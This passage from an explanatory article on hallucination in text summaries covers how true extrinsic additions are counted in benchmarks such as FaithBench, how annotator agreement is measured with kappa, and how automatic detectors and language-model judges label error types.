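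Cao and colleagues looked only at entities. If a summary said that Ana Ruiz had resigned, they would have checked the name but not the resignation. The studies also used different models. Maynez and colleagues attribute BERTS2S's better result to knowledge from pre-training, and BART, a later pre-trained model, may have produced accurate additions more often.

Requiring all three annotators to agree also lowers the figure from Maynez and colleagues, which widens the gap between the two studies, but probably not by much, since their annotators rarely disagreed about truth. Cao and colleagues counted uncheckable entities as non-factual, which may narrow the gap, because their 51% would have been higher if some of those entities were true.

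In a newer study by Ding and colleagues, two annotators labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by models including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They called a sentence "Out-Dependent" if it followed from the document only with outside knowledge, and "Fabricated" if the document did not contradict it but neither the document nor outside knowledge supported it. About 9% of the sentences were Out-Dependent and 12% were Fabricated, so roughly 43% of the sentences in these two classes were true.

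| | Unit | Condition for "true" | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues, BERTS2S | One-sentence summary with extrinsic content | Three annotators find the whole summary true | 10% |
| Cao and colleagues, BART | Extrinsic entity | A search confirms the entity | 51% |
| Ding and colleagues, several recent models | Sentence that the document neither supports nor contradicts | The document and outside knowledge together support the sentence | About 43% |

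The last figure includes some statements that could be read as paraphrases rather than added facts. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus has worn the green jacket six times, and the summary says that he has won the Masters Tournament six times. The jacket is the winner's prize, so a golf fan would consider this a paraphrase, though it would be new information to other readers.

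### How the counting rule changes a ranking

FaithBench shows how this decision affects the scores of individual models. Bao and colleagues published it in 2024 with 660 summaries by ten models from eight families. They chose articles whose summaries automatic detectors often disagreed about, so the error rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary articles, and only the comparison between models is of much interest.

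Their "benign" label covers most true additions, and their "questionable" label covers cases on which reasonable people would differ. An evaluator can leave both out of the error rate or include them. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this makes a large difference:

| Labels that count as errors | Summaries with an error | Rank among ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted only | 49.18% | Fourth |
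| Unwanted, benign and questionable | 83.61% | Joint seventh |

These percentages correspond to 30 and 51 summaries out of 61. In 21 summaries, then, the worst that annotators found was benign or questionable content. Claude falls in the ranking because it had more such summaries than the models that overtook it. A company would choose Claude over those models if it wanted to avoid false statements, but would choose them over Claude if it wanted nothing beyond the source.

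With 61 summaries, the standard error of the 49.18% figure is about six percentage points, so differences between neighbouring places in the ranking mean little. Annotators also agreed poorly on whether content was benign or questionable. The 21 summaries cannot all be counted as cases of true additions, because questionable content may be false.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) gave each of the 750 summaries in a later release of FaithBench the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported. They labelled 396 summaries unwanted, 67 questionable, 84 benign and 203 consistent. The overall error rate is 53% if only unwanted content counts, 64% if benign content counts too, and 73% if questionable content is also included. The ranking of the ten models also changed with the type of hallucination counted.

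Researchers use these labels differently even when testing automatic detectors. According to Tamber and colleagues, the original FaithBench evaluation grouped benign summaries with consistent ones and questionable summaries with unwanted ones. In their own tests, they left out benign and questionable summaries as too ambiguous.

Ding and colleagues object that the definitions are too vague to apply consistently. In one case, a passage mentioned the Booker Prize's 46th year, and a summary gave the year as 2014. All the FaithBench annotators accepted this as consistent with the passage, although working out the year requires outside knowledge. "Out-Dependent" is a clearer label than "benign" because annotators don't have to guess whether a reader would welcome the addition.

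### Newer models

The models in FaithBench date from 2024 or earlier. Ding and colleagues reused many of its documents and added summaries by newer models, including GPT-5, which is now more than a year old. They classed 6% of GPT-5's sentences as unfaithful, meaning contradicted or fabricated, and another 16% as "Not Sure". Across the whole dataset, almost all "Not Sure" sentences are Out-Dependent. GPT-5's error rate is therefore 22% if the "Not Sure" sentences count as errors and 6% if they don't. For a model like this, the decision about true additions affects the reported rate more than the clear errors do.

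The choice doesn't always change how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 3% unfaithful sentences and a smaller "Not Sure" share than GPT-5, so it ranks ahead under both rules.

Claude's 3% is far below its 49% in FaithBench partly because Ding and colleagues counted sentences instead of summaries. The dataset averages five sentences per summary, so 3% of sentences could affect at most about 15% of summaries. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the new labels and the choice of documents, since the researchers removed short and self-contradictory ones.

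Vectara, the company behind FaithBench, has a newer leaderboard that ranks models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, by hallucination rate. Readers can't tell from a single rate whether a model scored badly because it invented facts or because it added correct ones. The same problem arises when researchers merge existing labels. Huang and Lane reduced FaithBench's labels to "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated" and reported that 15.4% of the words in its summaries were hallucinated. Readers can't use the merged labels to recalculate that figure under a different rule for accurate additions.

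Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, similarly complain that earlier evaluations tested either faithfulness or truth in the world, although real hallucinations usually involve both. Annotators who have followed the checking procedure have already recorded which additions are true. Publishing the number of true additions separately takes no further work and lets a hospital and a newspaper calculate different error rates from the same study.

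## Measuring and improving agreement between annotators

Published error counts are useful only if another careful annotator would get similar ones. Researchers check this by having two or more people label the same summaries. Frequent disagreement means that an annotator is making mistakes or that the instructions allow more than one answer. Agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because annotators can share a misunderstanding.

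### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which annotators chose the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two annotators label two sets of 100 errors and agree on 80 errors in each, so raw agreement is 80% for both. In the balanced set, they agree on "intrinsic" 30 times and "extrinsic" 50 times, while in the lopsided set they agree on "intrinsic" twice and "extrinsic" 78 times. In the lopsided set, they would have agreed almost as often if they had each labelled at random, choosing "extrinsic" nearly nine times out of ten.

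Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both annotators had labelled at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If the 20 disagreements split evenly, each annotator in the balanced set used "intrinsic" 40 times and "extrinsic" 60 times. Chance agreement is then 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, and kappa is 0.28 / 0.48 = 0.58. In the lopsided set, each annotator used the labels 12 and 88 times, so chance agreement is 0.79 and kappa is only 0.05.

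Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also works with missing labels and can weight some disagreements more heavily than others. Researchers often call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial" and one above 0.8 "almost perfect", but these bands are conventions that don't account for how hard the task was.

### Linguists, attorneys and doctors

Ramprasad and colleagues published raw agreement and kappa for their error categories, which makes it possible to work out the chance agreement as (*p*ₒ − κ) / (1 − κ):

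| Domain and annotators | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, two linguists | 0.86 | 0.45 | about 0.75 |
| Bills, two attorneys | 0.78 | 0.17 | about 0.73 |
| Medical articles, two doctors | 0.92 | 0.10 | about 0.91 |

The doctors have the highest raw agreement and the lowest kappa. Ramprasad and colleagues attribute the low kappas mainly to skewed labels. Most summary sentences contained no error, particularly in medicine, where they found an average of 0.16 inconsistent sentences per summary.

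This explanation makes sense only if the category figures include sentences that neither annotator marked, which they probably do. If they didn't, a chance agreement of 0.75 for news would mean that a single error type made up about 85% of the labels, but the news errors were a mixture. The figures therefore combine agreement on whether a sentence contains an error with agreement on the type of error.

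Skewed labels make the medical kappa unreliable. A common approximation for its standard error is √(*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ)/*n*) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *n* is the number of items. With about 400 medical sentences, the standard error is 0.15, so a kappa of 0.10 is compatible with both no agreement beyond chance and a value near 0.4.

But skewed labels don't lower kappa by themselves. If both doctors had marked the same 16 sentences and no others, their kappa would have been 1. The summary-level figures suggest that there were few errors to find and that the doctors mostly found different ones. For 100 medical summaries, raw agreement was 0.85 and kappa was 0.15. Those values imply that both doctors flagged about two summaries, while another 15 were flagged by only one doctor.

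The attorneys' result is harder to explain by skew. Chance agreement was about the same for bills as for news, yet kappa was 0.17 for bills and 0.45 for news. By the same approximation, the standard errors are 0.08 and 0.07, so the gap of 0.28 is unlikely to be sampling error. Either the attorneys understood the task differently from each other or they overlooked different errors.

For news, the linguists chose different categories for roughly half of the sentences they both marked as containing an error. Their raw agreement was 0.91 on whether a sentence contained an error and 0.86 on the category. The five-point drop corresponds to about 17 of the 343 sentences, which both linguists marked but categorised differently. The kappa of 0.65 for marking sentences implies that they both marked about 36. Rounding makes this estimate loose, and some of the 17 disagreements may have been about whether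 an addition was true, since the form had three extrinsic options.

For bills, the same comparison shows only a small drop, from 0.79 to 0.78. The attorneys disagreed mainly about which sentences contained errors. The medical figures show almost nothing about error types, because the two doctors marked so few of the same sentences.

### Why the published figures cannot be ranked

Other studies report much higher agreement, but they measured different things:

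| Study | Agreement | What annotators chose between | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues, type | Fleiss's kappa 0.67–0.73 | Faithful, intrinsic, extrinsic | Word |
| Maynez and colleagues, truth | Fleiss's kappa 0.88–0.91 | True, false | Summary with unsupported content |
| Cao and colleagues | Fleiss's kappa 0.81 | Supported, factual, non-factual, intrinsic | Entity |
| CLIFF, as listed by Tang and colleagues | Kappa 0.35 for XSum, 0.45 for CNN/DailyMail | Correct, intrinsic, extrinsic, world knowledge | Word |
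| Cheang and colleagues | 68–85% matching, with no correction for chance | Faithful, factual, outdated, non-verifiable | Apparently all the summaries of one article |
| Bao and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha 0.58–0.75 | Degrees of severity | Summary |

None of these figures measures only agreement on whether an error is intrinsic or extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues come closest, but their figure for error type also includes agreement that a word is faithful. It also counts each word separately. The marked spans averaged six to eight words, so when all three annotators marked the same span, that one decision counted about six to eight times.

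Span counts suggest that annotators agreed less often on intrinsic errors than on extrinsic ones. For BERTS2S, the three annotators together marked 530 intrinsic spans and 1,520 extrinsic ones. All three agreed on at least one intrinsic word in about 85 summaries and on at least one extrinsic word in about 320. If each annotator marked one span of the relevant type in each of these summaries, those spans make up about 48% of the intrinsic total and 63% of the extrinsic total. The other summarisers and the journalists' own sentences show the same pattern. These estimates are rough because a summary can contain several spans.

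The annotators agreed very closely on truth, even though they judged few of the unfaithful summaries to be true. This is further evidence that skewed labels do not always produce a low kappa. Truth was also easier to judge in this study, because one clearly false detail was enough to make the whole summary count as false.

Five annotators labelled 800 entities for Cao and colleagues, with a kappa of 0.81. If those entities had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, chance agreement was about 0.50 and raw agreement about 0.91. The doctors in Ramprasad and colleagues' study had almost the same raw agreement, 0.92, but a kappa of only 0.10. Nearly all of the difference in kappa comes from the doctors' higher chance agreement. Only about 2% of the entities in Cao and colleagues' full dataset were intrinsic errors, so their kappa mostly measures agreement on whether an entity was supported,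 unsupported but true, or unsupported and false.

The CLIFF figures come from two experts who labelled summaries word by word. Their kappa for XSum, a news dataset, was about half of what Maynez and colleagues report for the same dataset. Agreement could be lower because the experts had an additional label for world knowledge, or because they labelled summaries by newer models, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

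Cheang and colleagues' matching rates look respectable, but most of the PEGASUS summaries of CNN articles were faithful, so two annotators would often have matched by chance. However, the standard for a match may have been demanding. The percentages for all of their models seem to have the same denominator, which suggests that an article counted as a match only if the two annotators agreed on every summary of it.

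Bao and colleagues measured agreement on severity. They reduced each annotator's labels for a summary to the worst one, so two people who marked different passages as "unwanted" counted as agreeing, even if one chose "intrinsic" and the other "extrinsic". Alpha was 0.748 for separating "consistent" from "unwanted" summaries, 0.679 when "benign" counted as consistent, and 0.58 with "questionable" as a third class. All three values are for labels given after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0, although most of them were specialists in detecting hallucinations.

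Figures can also change when later papers cite them. Tang and colleagues list a kappa of 0.80 for Maynez and colleagues' dataset. The original results don't include this value, but it is very close to the average of the type and truth figures. Quoting it as agreement on intrinsic and extrinsic errors overstates how reliable that labelling was.

### Conflicts between datasets

Agreement within a team doesn't guarantee agreement between teams. When Tang and colleagues merged nine datasets, they found 100 summaries that were labelled consistent with the article in one dataset and inconsistent in another. Of these conflicts, 98 were between Maynez and colleagues' dataset and FRANK, in which crowd workers labelled individual sentences. The other two were between FRANK and SummEval, a set of news summaries that people scored from 1 to 5. Tang and colleagues settled all 100 cases by their own judgement.

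They also inspected 30 faulty summaries from each of three datasets (Maynez and colleagues', FRANK and CLIFF) to test their conversion of the error types. One common problem was that they and the original annotators disagreed over whether an error was intrinsic or extrinsic. They attribute these disagreements to the original annotation, not the conversion. They mention "several cases" but give no number, so this is evidence that the two labels get swapped, but it doesn't show how often.

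The mix of errors found in a model's summaries can also depend on who annotated them. Goyal and Durrett's annotations of BART's XSum summaries contain relatively more intrinsic errors, while the CLIFF annotations of the same model contain more extrinsic noun-phrase errors. The summaries may not have been the same, so some of the difference may come from the choice of articles. Still, a developer deciding what to fix in BART might have reached a different conclusion depending on which dataset they used.

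### Reviewing old labels with a model's help

Some disagreements arise because one annotator overlooked an error. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tested how often this explains conflicts between human labels and language models' labels. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check 1,600 summaries from SummEval and 235 from QAGS-C, another set of news summaries. Each model gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported passage it found, if any.

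At least one model's label differed from the dataset's for 242 SummEval summaries and 41 QAGS-C summaries. Two of the researchers reviewed the first 100 SummEval conflicts and all 41 from QAGS-C. They worked separately at first and saw the original label and both models' explanations. They agreed with each other on 83% of the SummEval conflicts they reviewed and 88% of those from QAGS-C.

In their final decisions, the reviewers overturned the old label in 78 of the 100 SummEval cases and 22 of the 41 QAGS-C cases. They agreed with a model far more often when it had flagged an error missing from the dataset's labels (72 of 78 cases) than when it had found no error in a summary labelled as faulty (28 of 63).

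A fluent explanation may have swayed the reviewers. Atasoy and colleagues accept that seeing the reasons and passages can influence decisions, but they didn't have anyone judge the same summaries without them. The difference between 72 of 78 and 28 of 63 may therefore have arisen because reviewers deferred to a confident explanation, or because an error is easier to confirm once a model has pointed to it. A fair test would give some reviewers no explanation and others a plausible but wrong one.

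The procedure also favoured the models when the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion. A vote then decided the label, with the old label and each model's label counting as one vote each, so the models' label won whenever the models agreed with each other. This can have affected at most 22 of the 141 cases, because the reviewers agreed from the start on the rest.

An earlier study, *SUMMEDITS*, supports the same conclusion. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) hired an annotator to read GPT-4's explanations for 101 summaries that the model had marked as faulty but that Tang and colleagues' merged collection labelled consistent. The annotator accepted 80 of the explanations as correct or partly correct, which means that at least 6% of the labels examined in the study were wrong. Here too the annotator saw the explanations first, but an invented error is fairly easy to expose by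 reading the article, so persuasion is unlikely to account for most of the 80.

Both studies used only two labels, faulty or not, so they don't directly show whether reviewers would also overturn intrinsic and extrinsic labels. But their results suggest that older human labels miss errors of both types.

### Agreement on finer error types

*LongNovel* (2026) is one of the few studies to report agreement for each type of error. It contains summaries of long passages from novels, some with errors that a model planted on purpose. Two researchers in language processing checked 204 of the summaries, comparing each faulty summary with a sound one of the same passage. Their agreement on whether a summary was faulty was 0.902, and Cohen's kappa for the separate types was as follows:

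| Error type | Cases | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated event | 37 | 1.00 |
| Cause | 23 | 1.00 |
| Number | 22 | 1.00 |
| Relationship between characters | 14 | 1.00 |
| Entity | 44 | 0.95 |
| Altered event | 48 | 0.91 |
| Reversed meaning | 16 | 0.88 |
| Order of events | 34 | 0.82 |

An "altered event" contradicts the novel and a "fabricated event" has no basis in it, so these two classes resemble intrinsic and extrinsic errors when those are defined by whether the summary contradicts its source. The researchers agreed well on both. Other classes can include both kinds of error. A "cause" error, for instance, can reverse the cause given in the novel or invent one. Errors in the order of events had the lowest kappa, perhaps because annotators have to compare passages that are far apart.

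These values are probably close to the best achievable, because the researchers had no time limit and had a sound summary next to each faulty one, which helps an annotator locate the error. Evaluators of ordinary summaries rarely have a sound version for comparison. The smallest class has only 14 cases, so a few more could easily lower its perfect score.

Agreement was lower in *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), even though the annotators only had to compare an original text with an edited version containing one planted error. Trained native speakers classified the change as affecting an entity, a relation or a whole sentence, or as no valid error. Averaged over answers to questions and summaries of dialogues, Cohen's kappa was 0.83 for English, 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi. The editing model produced more ungrammatical text in Turkish and Hindi,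 which may have made some changes harder to classify. Agreement is unlikely to be much higher when annotators have to find natural errors in full articles and then classify them.

### Causes of disagreement and what to do about them

Annotators' labels often show why they disagreed, which a low kappa alone does not. The five causes below produce different patterns in the labels and need different remedies, some of which are much better supported by evidence than others.

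**Different definitions.** Two annotators using different definitions mark the same words but choose opposite types, usually in a consistent direction. The remedy is to choose one definition in advance and record contradiction and origin as separate yes-or-no answers. A pilot round should include cases like the "9 to 2" vote, where the definitions give different labels. Maynez and colleagues ran two pilots and reached fairly high agreement, but they published no figures from before the training. No study in the table above had the same annotators use both definitions, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

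When annotators set different limits on inference, one marks many more passages than the other. Bao and colleagues give the example of a summary that describes a train as "almost 3 hours" late when it was 2 hours and 45 minutes late. They label this "questionable", but a strict annotator might mark it as an error and a relaxed one might not mark it at all. Worked examples in the instructions should help, as should a separate label for borderline cases.

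Laban and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for using a "borderline" label. They started with summaries that an annotator had verified and had a model make many small edits to each one. The same annotator then judged whether each edit introduced an error and could choose "borderline" when unsure. With the borderline cases removed, agreement across ten kinds of text was 0.92. However, removing hard cases makes the dataset easier and does not improve the annotators' judgment. A study that counts errors in real summaries has to keep the borderline cases and report them separately.

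Annotators can disagree because they have marked different amounts of text or labelled different errors in the same sentence. Giving them a fixed list of items to label avoids this. Cao and colleagues did so by extracting the entities first, which probably contributed to their high kappa, though their annotators also had fewer kinds of error to consider. A list of short claims would suit most studies better because it would cover more than a list of entities. If annotators mark spans freely, the researchers should state how much two spans must overlap to count as a match.

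Some disagreements come from **missed errors**, which one annotator marks and the other accepts as soon as somebody points them out. The doctors' results seem to fit this pattern, as do the first-round results of Bao and colleagues, who note that even experienced professionals miss hallucinations.

Two studies of US bills suggest that annotators agree less when they have to search long documents for errors. Ramprasad and colleagues' attorneys had to check summaries against long bills, and their kappa for marking sentences was 0.17. Laban and colleagues used the same collection of bills, but their annotators only judged small edits to summaries they had already checked, and agreement was 0.90. The studies also differ in other ways, including the removal of borderline cases, but legal language alone can't explain the attorneys' disagreement.

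The easiest remedy is a second round in which each annotator judges every passage that either of them marked, without knowing who marked it. Bao and colleagues also gave their annotators a tool that highlights the source sentences closest in meaning to a selected passage, but did not test how much it helped. A language model can suggest further passages to check. To limit its influence, researchers can hide its reasons until the annotator has decided, and mix in some passages that the model classified as correct.

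Discussion also raises agreement, but partly because annotators defer to each other. Bao and colleagues told annotators to keep their labels if they were confident in them. Even so, agreement measured after discussion describes the final labels, not how well people can apply the instructions independently. A study should report agreement both before and after discussion.

**Different outside evidence.** Two annotators may agree that an addition is extrinsic but disagree on whether it is true, because only one finds a page that confirms it or because they use different reference dates. The checking procedure described earlier should prevent most of these disagreements. In Maynez and colleagues' study, annotators who used Wikipedia and Google had high agreement on whether whole summaries were true, but this doesn't show how well they would agree on separate additions or on whether information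 is outdated. Cao and colleagues' rule that uncheckable additions count as non-factual also makes agreement easier, since annotators don't have to decide whether a claim is false or just impossible to confirm.

### Reporting agreement in stages

A single kappa for all categories hides most of these differences. Reporting three figures is more informative: agreement on whether each item contains an error, agreement on type among the errors that both annotators marked, and agreement on truth among those that both called extrinsic. Publishing the full table of label pairs is better still, because readers can calculate whichever figure they need and see which labels annotators confuse.

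Measuring agreement on error type requires a reasonable number of errors that both annotators marked. With 80% raw agreement and labels as balanced as in the first example above, the standard error of kappa is about 0.19 with 20 shared errors and about 0.08 with 100. At the rate implied by Ramprasad and colleagues' news results, annotators would have to label nearly 300 summaries to find 100 shared errors. In their medical sample, only about 2% of summaries were flagged by both doctors, so a random sample would need several thousand summaries. For medical texts, it makes more sense to measure agreement on type with a separate set of summaries chosen because they are likely to contain errors, and to use the random sample only to estimate how common errors are.

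## Assigning the labels automatically

The experts in Ramprasad and colleagues' study cost about $10 per summary, so evaluators who want labels for thousands of summaries usually use software. Three methods can supply at least some of the labels, but so far they are better at finding errors than at telling the types apart.

### Comparing each sentence with the source

The first method uses a natural language inference model, which estimates how likely one text is to entail, contradict or be neutral towards another. *Faithful by Design* (2026) applied such a model to 1,800 summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers paired each summary sentence with the full trial record, and the inference model gave each pair probabilities of entailment and contradiction.

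To turn such output into labels, an evaluator takes the most probable of the three relations. An entailed sentence is faithful, a contradicted one contains an intrinsic error, and a neutral one contains an extrinsic error. With made-up probabilities, the Norvale statements might come out like this:

| Summary sentence | Entailed | Contradicted | Neutral | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted 9 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.07 | Intrinsic |
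| Ruiz voted against the closure | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 | Extrinsic |
| The library opened in 1950 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | Extrinsic |

These labels follow the definition by contradiction. The method can't assign labels by origin, because the three probabilities don't show where the wrong words came from. It would label both "Mayor Tom Reed" and "9 to 2" as contradictions, although only the first uses the article's own terms. Searching the article for the wrong words could show where they came from, but someone would first have to identify them.

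*Faithful by Design* did not sort errors by type. Its main score is the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5, so contradicted and neutral sentences lower it equally. It also reports the average probability of contradiction, but that isn't a count of intrinsic errors, because ten sentences with a probability of 0.1 give the same average as one certain contradiction and nine sentences at zero.

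In long sources, a detector can also miss support that is spread across several sentences. SummaC, an older detector, compares the summary with the source one pair of sentences at a time and then combines the scores. Suppose a summary says that the mayor opposed closing the library. The article supports this, but its third sentence reads only "Mayor Ana Ruiz opposed it", and the reader needs the earlier sentences to know what "it" means. A pairwise comparison may therefore find only neutral pairs and label the faithful summary sentence extrinsic.

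### A classifier based on two probabilities

Cao and colleagues built a classifier for a different purpose, to estimate whether an added name, date or number is true. It works on one entity at a time and uses three features:

- The **prior** is the probability that a language model gives the entity when it reads the rest of the summary without the source.
- The **posterior** is the probability that a second model gives the entity when it reads the source as well.
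- The **overlap** is 1 if the entity appears in the source and 0 if it does not.

If *e* is an entity made up of words *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, *c* is the rest of the summary and *S* is the source, the two probabilities are:

$$p_{\text{prior}}(e) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(e_t \mid e_1,\dots,e_{t-1}, c) \qquad p_{\text{post}}(e) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P'(e_t \mid e_1,\dots,e_{t-1}, c, S)$$

*P* and *P*′ are different models, and only *P*′ was trained on pairs of articles and summaries. The idea is that access to the source should do little to raise the probability of a false entity.

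The classifier then finds the 20 hand-labelled entities with the most similar features and takes a majority vote. One vote decides whether the source supports the entity, and another decides whether the entity is true. Here is how this might work for two versions of a summary that gives the library's opening date, again with made-up numbers:

| | "1931" | "1950" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.02 | 0.02 |
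| Posterior | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbours that the source supports | 3 | 1 |
| Neighbours that are unsupported but true | 13 | 4 |
| Neighbours that are unsupported and not true | 4 | 15 |
| First vote | Unsupported, 17 to 3 | Unsupported, 19 to 1 |
| Second vote | True, 16 to 4 | Not true, 15 to 5 |

Reading an article with no opening date can make "1931" more likely because the second model trained on XSum, where the journalists' sentences often add such facts. In Cao and colleagues' data, the average posterior was 0.763 for supported entities, 0.599 for true additions and 0.133 for the rest. When they trained the second model on CNN/DailyMail instead, many of the true additions got a very low posterior. The method therefore judges whether an entity is true from what the model happened to learn, without looking anything up. The opening date of a small-town library would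 probably get a low posterior even if it were right, and a politician's former title might get a high one.

On the test set, the first vote was right for 93.09% of entities. A word check, which only looks for the entity in the source, was right for 92.93%, a difference of about one entity in roughly 830. The second vote was right for 90.95%, against 81.25% for the word check. But about 85% of the labelled entities were true, so a program that called everything true would have scored about 85%, only about 6 points below the second vote.

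In a three-way test, the classifier mislabelled 44% of the non-factual additions, and only 61% of the entities it labelled as true additions actually were.

Cao and colleagues left the 55 intrinsic errors out of these experiments, so the classifier has no intrinsic label. It would probably label "Tom Reed" in "Mayor Tom Reed" as supported, since the name is in the article.

### Prompting a language model with the error types

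The third method is to give a general-purpose language model, called a judge, the source, the summary and written definitions of the errors, and ask it for a label and a reason. Lee and colleagues have their judge score one error type at a time from 0 to 100, using a definition and some examples, and they treat the scores as signals rather than as correct labels. *From Tokens to Semantics* runs GPT-4.1 twice with its ten error classes and counts any problem flagged in either run. This should catch more errors but also produce more false alarms.

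Definitions can also help a judge with the simpler task of deciding whether a summary contains any error. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, listed five types of error in the prompt: a wrong predicate, a wrong entity, a wrong time or place, a wrong pronoun reference, and added information. The judge looked for each type and passed the summary only if it found none. The table compares this prompt with a plain question about consistency, both given to the same GPT-3.5 model. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries the judge flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing gives 50%.

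| Prompt | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 60.0% | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Five error types | 69.0% | 72.2% | 62.8% |

The list of types helped considerably on one news dataset and slightly on the other, but hurt on dialogues. Adding examples of each type made no consistent difference.

Ramnath and colleagues ran a similar comparison with newer judges on their 192 dialogue summaries. With the basic prompt, the judges checked whether a sentence contradicted the dialogue or added something new. The longer prompt defined the researchers' error classes. Balanced accuracy for whole summaries rose from 66.1% to 67.2% for GPT-5 and from 65.4% to 68.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but fell from 64.4% to 61.0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Only about 57 of the summaries were free of hallucinations, so changes of this size could well be due to chance. The annotators had used the same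 error classes, which gives the longer prompt an advantage.

### Which errors older detectors missed

Tang and colleagues measured recall, the share of faulty summaries that a detector flags, separately for each type of error. The detectors only decided whether a summary was faulty, and the types came from human labels. QuestEval and QAFactEval generate questions and compare the answers that the summary and the source give, while both versions of SummaC use natural language inference. These are the results for errors in noun phrases:

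| Detector | CNN/DailyMail, intrinsic | CNN/DailyMail, extrinsic | XSum, intrinsic | XSum, extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 62.8% | 72.3% | 33.2% | 40.6% |
| SummaC-ZS | 66.1% | 81.8% | 50.0% | 48.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.8% | 76.4% | 54.1% | 64.5% |
| QAFactEval | 56.3% | 79.1% | 66.8% | 55.1% |
| ChatGPT, plain question | 56.3% | 63.2% | 83.2% | 74.2% |

On CNN/DailyMail, every detector missed more intrinsic errors than extrinsic ones. On XSum the pattern was mixed, and the four older detectors' recall on extrinsic errors was 12 to 33 percentage points lower. Tang and colleagues write that the ChatGPT prompts had higher recall on CNN/DailyMail, but in their figures the plain question had lower recall there.

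Unequal recall distorts the apparent mix of errors. If CNN/DailyMail summaries contained 100 noun-phrase errors of each type, QAFactEval would flag about 79 extrinsic and 56 intrinsic ones, and a developer might conclude that the models mostly invent things.

These figures are mainly of historical interest, because about 90% of the summaries came from models older than BART. False alarms also don't lower recall, so a detector that flagged every summary would score 100%.

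### FaithBench and FaithJudge

Bao and colleagues tested twelve detectors on FaithBench. GPT-4-Turbo had the best balanced accuracy, 57.65%, which is not much better than guessing. But they had chosen articles on which detectors disagreed, and they had used some of the tested detectors to make that choice, which puts those detectors at a particular disadvantage. Detectors do much better on less selective collections. With a single prompt, Tamber and colleagues measured 62.5% for GPT-4o on FaithBench but 80.4% and 85.1% on two other sets of summaries.

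Tamber and colleagues then developed FaithJudge, which gives the judge other summaries of the same article along with the human annotations of their errors. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so the judge reads nine annotated ones before it assesses the tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%, from 68.8% for the best prompt without annotated summaries, but it did not improve with the small model Llama-3.1-8B.

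The annotated summaries probably help because different models make errors on the same passages, and the annotations mark those passages for the judge. FaithJudge therefore works only on articles that people have already annotated. It suits a leaderboard that tests each new model on a fixed set of articles, but it can't check summaries of newly published ones.

FaithJudge is also still poor at recognising true additions. When Tamber and colleagues used it to label summaries as "consistent", "benign" or "unwanted", it labelled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries correctly. It labelled 51 of them consistent and 23 unwanted.

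### False alarms

Only a small share of the sentences in most modern summaries are wrong, so even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, tested detectors on summaries of long documents. In one collection, people had marked 392 of 5,299 sentences as wrong. The three detectors they examined in detail flagged between 904 and 1,179 sentences, and for each, about three quarters or more of the flagged sentences were correct. One of the three, the prompted system FineSurE, flagged 65% of the sentences with information from outside the source and 84% of those with a wrong entity.

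The detectors' scores also became less informative as the summarisers improved. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the human scores was 0.54 for summaries by older models such as BART, but 0.02 for summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Part of this drop may be statistical, because a correlation shrinks when nearly all the summaries are good.

More recent judges have the same problem. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several judges with one human annotator on 492 summary sentences. The most accurate, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. If 7% of sentences are wrong, as in Zhong and Litman's collection, a judge that mislabels 10% to 14% of sentences makes more mistakes than there are wrong sentences. However, some of the disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes.

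### Naming the type of error

A judge that finds an error may still misclassify it. In *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback*, Oh et al. (2024) tested both abilities in Llama-3-8B, a small model. It detected faulty sentences with a balanced accuracy of 57.4%, but picked the correct error type from seven options 14.3% of the time, the same rate as random guessing. After training on labels from a larger model, it reached 73.4% for detection and 27.8% for the error type.

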